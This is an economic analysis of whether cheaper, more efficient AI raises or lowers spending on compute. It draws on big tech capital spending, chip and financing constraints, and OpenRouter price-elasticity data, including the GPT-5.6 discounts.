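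Chip rental prices are another clue. If better algorithms reduced the need for compute, owners of idle chips would have to lower their prices. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks prices may be trending upwards. He would expect this if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips, because each chip could do more valuable work and buyers would pay more for it. Rising prices and rising purchases together point to growing demand, but they don't show how much of that growth comes from better algorithms rather than other causes, such as a wave of new customers.

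### When chips, power or money run short

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts in October 2026 that "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Microsoft's capex that quarter was $45.2 billion, less than analysts had predicted, because other companies delivered data centre capacity late (both reported in Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft also lowered its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion. From the lower number alone, a forecaster might have concluded that Microsoft needed less compute.

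During a chip shortage, demand can rise or fall without changing spending. Suppose chip makers can produce a million chips a year, charge a fixed price and have orders for 1.4 million. A new algorithm then lets customers do the same work with fewer chips, and orders drop to 1.1 million. The chip makers still sell a million, so spending stays the same. It would also stay the same if the algorithm instead made AI so useful that orders rose to two million. In both cases, the change in demand would show up in the backlog of orders, or in chip prices if sellers are free to raise them.

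Electricity imposes a similar limit. The largest AI data centres now need almost a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, and a site that has used up its grid connection's capacity can't add more chips, however high demand is.

Companies try to avoid shortages by ordering years ahead, and those orders delay any cut in spending. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its planned capex for the year. Some of that money is for energy and for hardware it will resell. Even so, an efficiency breakthrough this winter could do little to reduce what Alphabet spends in 2027.

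A shortage of money may limit spending before a shortage of demand does. Epoch AI found that the five companies' cash spending on property and equipment had grown about 70% a year since early 2023, while the cash coming in from their businesses had grown about 23% a year. On those trends, the spending would equal the incoming cash by around the third quarter of 2026. The companies would then need outside money or savings to cover about 28% of the spending after one year and almost half after two.

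Third-quarter results roughly matched this trend. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than their businesses brought in. Epoch AI's trend implied that Alphabet would not reach that point until early 2027, though a fine and a large purchase of inventory for resale worsened its position. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's capex was 121% of its operating cash flow, and that it raised $12.4 billion by selling shares and $28.7 billion by issuing notes, a form of debt. Alphabet could still report a profit because accountants spread the cost of a server over about six years, even though the company pays the cash upfront.

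Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October, the worst trading day in its history, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Amazon's fell about 7% the same evening. Both companies had also missed analysts' forecasts, and Alphabet's search business was slowing, so heavy spending was not the only reason. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after it reported strong cloud growth, so investors were not punishing every company that spent heavily on AI.

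A lower share price makes it harder to pay for data centres by selling stock. After a 13% fall, Alphabet would have to sell about 15% more shares to raise the same sum. According to S&P Global (2026), investment booms usually end when the return on the next project no longer exceeds the cost of financing it, and a period of lower investment follows. Capex could therefore fall in 2027 while customers were still waiting for capacity. If that happened soon after another announcement like DeepSeek's, the cut would look like proof that efficiency had reduced the need for chips, even though companies had made it because financing had become too expensive.

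## How strongly do buyers respond when AI gets cheaper?

Since spending totals can't isolate the effect of efficiency, it would help to know whether the price elasticity of demand for AI is above one. Most public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes, and its data suggest an elasticity close to one. But the data mostly measure how buyers move between sellers, or how use and prices changed in the same months. A forecast of compute spending depends on how the whole market responds to lower prices over several years, which nobody has measured well.

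### Different prices for the same model

Better models cost more and attract more use, so simply comparing cheap models with expensive ones would make buyers seem less sensitive to price than they are. To avoid this problem, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies open-source models. Any company with enough chips can download these models and sell access to them, so several providers often offer the same one at different prices. The paper uses 32,539 observations from OpenRouter, each covering one provider's sales of one model on one day, and adjusts for differences in speed, delay and the length of text a provider could handle.

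Across all models available on a given day, a 1% lower price went with only 0.55% more tokens. Among providers of the same model, the figure was 1.08%. The strictest analysis also accounted for lasting differences between providers and daily changes in each model's popularity, so it relied on providers changing their prices relative to rivals selling the same model. It gave an elasticity of 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so the true elasticity may be below one.

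The elasticity of the whole market should be lower still. Suppose one provider cuts its price by 10% and sells 11% more tokens. If all the extra sales came from another provider of the same model, total use hasn't changed and the market-wide elasticity is zero. OpenRouter's software adds to this switching because customers can let it choose a provider partly by price. For these reasons, Demirer and colleagues interpret their result as evidence against a Jevons paradox in the short run.

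Buyers' reactions to short-term price changes don't show how they would respond to a lasting fall. A company may need months to decide whether to use AI for a task and to build the software, so it has little reason to react to a price that changes from day to day. Many of these changes don't last. About half of the price changes recorded in overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) returned a model to a price it had had within the previous 30 days. Companies might start projects after a permanent fall that they would not start after a temporary one. Demirer and colleagues note that the enormous growth in token use is consistent with this explanation, but that growth could also have had little to do with price.

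When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model released the same month, seemed to add to total use instead, as one would expect if low prices brought in new kinds of work. But these are before-and-after comparisons, and most releases made little visible difference to the platform's overall growth.

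### The GPT-5.6 discounts

In summer 2026, OpenAI cut prices far more sharply than the providers in that study usually did. GPT-5.6 came in three versions: Luna, the cheapest; Terra, in the middle; and Sol, the most powerful. OpenRouter customers got half off Luna and Terra from 27 July to 14 August. On 30 July, OpenAI also cut its list prices by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, which brought those customers' total discounts to 90% and 60%. Sol stayed at full price. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, OpenAI said the list-price cuts passed on savings from making the models more efficient to run. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also points to pressure from cheap Chinese models.

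OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily use during the discounts with daily use in the weeks before. The last two columns below are calculated from its figures, assuming customers received the combined discount throughout.

| Model | Price, compared with before | Tokens, multiplied by | Customer spending, multiplied by | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 10% | 13.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
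| Terra | 40% | 5.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Sol | 100% | 1.1 | 1.1 | |

The discount was only 50% for the first three days, so spending on Luna probably rose somewhat more than this. Customers spent more on both discounted models.

Buyers may still have spent less on AI overall. Terra and Luna together grew from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens on OpenRouter, and about three quarters of that gain in share came from other companies' models. If a customer moves a job from a rival charging Luna's old price to Luna at a tenth of that price, spending on Luna rises but the customer's bill falls by 90%. Switching like this would have cancelled the whole increase in spending on Luna if it accounted for only 3% of Luna's additional tokens. The equivalent figure for Terra is about 27%. Rivals' token use still rose slightly during the discounts, so they mostly lost a share of the market's growth.

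Use was also growing over time, which complicates the comparison. All three models had launched on 9 July, less than three weeks before the discounts, so developers were still trying them out. Sol is a useful check because it launched on the same day and its use rose only 11%. But the extra discount ended on 14 August, doubling the price of both Luna and Terra, and their combined use over the next six days still averaged 38% more than during the discounts. Customers were evidently still adopting the models for reasons other than that week's price. They may have been responding slowly to the permanent cuts, or this may have been the ordinary spread of a popular new product.

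About 32% of the customers who had used Luna or Terra during the discounts were still using one of them in those six days, and 18% were using at least as much as before. Total use rose even though most of these customers had stopped using either model, so a minority of large customers must account for most of that use. The elasticity may therefore depend heavily on a few companies whose products use AI in large volumes.

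### Why OpenRouter's elasticity fell in 2026

In November, OpenRouter released new figures for all the paid use it counts. *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that customers used 44 times as many paid tokens in the week of 16 November as in the week of 5 January, but spent only 7.6 times as much because the average price per token fell by 83%. In the latest four weeks, however, tokens rose 39% over the previous four while spending stayed flat. OpenRouter's measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth.

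Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, took this as a sign that the Jevons paradox was weakening, but wrongly described the elasticity as falling "ever closer to zero" when it is approaching one. At zero, use would not have grown in response to lower prices, and spending in those four weeks would have dropped by 28% instead of holding steady.

The measure relates growth in tokens to the fall in the average price, but it does not account for growth that would have happened at constant prices. Suppose new customers and better models would have multiplied token use fivefold between January and November even if prices had not changed. The fall in price would then explain the remaining 8.8-fold increase, which implies an elasticity of 1.2. If use would have grown tenfold anyway, the elasticity is only 0.8. The elasticity is exactly 1 if use would have grown 7.6-fold anyway, the same as the growth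 in spending. If use would have grown by more than that, falling prices held spending down.

The same problem can make the measure fall even when buyers' behavior hasn't changed. If use grows 79% in one quarter while the average price falls 10%, the measure is 5.5. If use grows 79% again the next quarter but the price falls 40%, the measure drops to 1.1. Something like this probably happened in 2026, since use and spending rose more closely together early in the year, when prices were falling less. The decline from 5.5 to 1.2 is therefore weak evidence that demand is becoming saturated. The flat spending is stronger evidence, though it covers only four weeks.

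The average price can also fall without anyone cutting prices, if customers move to cheaper models. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) tracked 421 paid models between August and November and found that 76% never changed price. In November there were almost as many increases as cuts. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that Chinese open-source models went from a small fraction of OpenRouter's use in March to more than half by the summer. Much of the fall in the average price therefore probably came from customers switching to cheaper models, including new ones. Those models may be cheap because their developers found better methods, so efficiency could still be the ultimate cause. But customers who switch are choosing a different product, and its tokens are not directly comparable with those of the old one.

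OpenRouter's customers also differ from most buyers of AI. They include many startups, and programming made up nearly half of their use in late 2025. Programmers who can change models with a line of code will respond to prices faster than a bank that has signed an annual contract. OpenRouter's November figures exclude subscriptions, direct purchases from AI developers, free models and customers who use their own accounts with those developers.

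### Other buyers

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, publishes data on its business customers' AI purchases. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports that these companies' token use grew 11.1-fold while their spending grew 4.7-fold, which implies that spending per token fell by 58%. (Tunguz gives a 43% fall in price, which may come from a different calculation.) If all the growth in use were a response to price, the elasticity would be 2.8, but as with OpenRouter's measure, some of the growth may have had other causes. If use would have grown more than 4.7-fold at constant prices, the elasticity was below one. Kedrosky says that growth in token spending in Ramp's data slowed through most of 2026.

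Anthropic's revenue has grown faster. YipitData puts its annualised revenue at $47 billion in May 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. In a securities filing on 2 November, Anthropic reported $17 billion for the third quarter, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Revenue still grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, though that was down from 144% the quarter before. The customers who moved to cheap models on OpenRouter therefore don't represent the whole market.

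Anthropic's growth is poor evidence of a response to lower prices, though, because the company was raising the price of its best model. Tunguz writes in *There's not enough AI* that it launched Fable 5 in July at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5. Customers were paying more for a better product. This supports Barnett's performance effect, in which efficiency raises spending by making models more capable, more than the simple Jevons explanation, in which efficiency raises spending by making AI cheaper to use.

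### Two price trends

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on tests falls by a factor of five to ten each year, while the cost of running the newest frontier models on those tests has risen. The cost of a task depends on the price per token and the number of tokens used, and recent models use more tokens because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token fell by half but a model used six times as many tokens, the task would cost three times as much.

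Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token barely changed during 2025, because they kept moving to better models. They paid around $1 per million tokens for the text they sent and $2 to $4 for the text they received. Greater efficiency let them buy more capable AI at about the same price, and the amount they bought grew rapidly.

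In 2026 the average price on OpenRouter fell steeply, so many customers were now taking efficiency gains as lower bills rather than better models. This matters for forecasting because a customer who moves to a better model at the old price has no reason to spend less, while one who is satisfied with last year's performance may cut their bill by 90% and have little reason to spend the savings on more AI. Barnett's warning about saturated chatbots describes the second kind of customer.

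The answer can also depend on which price an analyst uses. In *Jevons Paradox in AI*, Dubach (2026) observes that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago, but that prices have fallen almost as fast, and concludes that cheaper AI does not increase revenue by itself. That conclusion holds if the quality of the models Google sold stayed the same. If customers moved to better models, they didn't get the full fall in price, and revenue grew by more than the comparison implies.

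### Fixed budgets and redesigned agents

Companies often set a budget for AI and then use as much as it will buy. If a manager has $10,000 a month for AI and the price of tokens halves, the team uses twice as many and still spends $10,000. The elasticity is then exactly one, and efficiency has no effect on spending. OpenRouter's data for the latest four weeks fit this pattern closely. Fortune (2026) reports that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023 while spending on language models rose. It also reports that companies had begun to limit use. Uber, for instance, capped each employee's use.

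A spending cap may be temporary. Companies often impose one after a year of rapid growth because they can't yet tell which uses are worthwhile, and they may raise it once they can. Until then, even a large efficiency gain would leave their spending unchanged.

Zhang and Zhang (2026) offer a reason why demand could still respond strongly over time. In their theoretical model, developers respond to cheaper tokens by redesigning their agents, the AI programs that carry out tasks in many steps. When tokens are expensive, a programming agent might write one solution and stop. If tokens cost a tenth as much, its developer could have it write five solutions, test each one and repair the best, using 20 times as many tokens and doubling the cost of each task. An elasticity measured over days or weeks would not capture this change, because developers need time to rebuild their products.

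This argument is about what developers could do, and no data yet show how large the effect is. Under a fixed budget, an agent that uses 20 times as many tokens will make Uber reach its cap sooner rather than spend more, unless the agent's work is so much better that Uber raises the cap or pays for it from another budget, such as the one for hiring contractors. The redesign argument therefore depends, like Barnett's substitution effect, on better AI doing work that people would otherwise pay someone else to do.

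### What buyers pay and what compute costs

These estimates all concern what customers pay for AI, which can change differently from what developers spend on compute. During the Luna discounts, for example, OpenRouter's customers used 13.8 times as many Luna tokens and paid about 1.4 times as much. If the compute needed per token stayed the same, OpenAI needed 13.8 times as much compute to serve these customers. Even if OpenAI had cut the compute per token by 80%, in line with the new list price, it needed about 2.8 times as much. The temporary 50% discount reduced OpenAI's revenue without saving any compute. Whether OpenAI had to spend more depends on whether it had idle chips to use.

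Demand for compute could be growing even though spending on OpenRouter is flat. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models cost about 87% less than closed models of similar measured ability. Part of that gap is probably the closed developers' margins, because many providers compete to sell the same open model at close to what it costs to run. When a customer switches to an open model, their bill may therefore fall much more than the compute they use. Consistent with this, *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that rental prices for AI chips rose in the same month that growth in customers' spending slowed from 40% to 8%.

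Margins on finished models also help pay for training new ones, so a price war could increase the compute developers need to serve customers while leaving them less money for the next training run.
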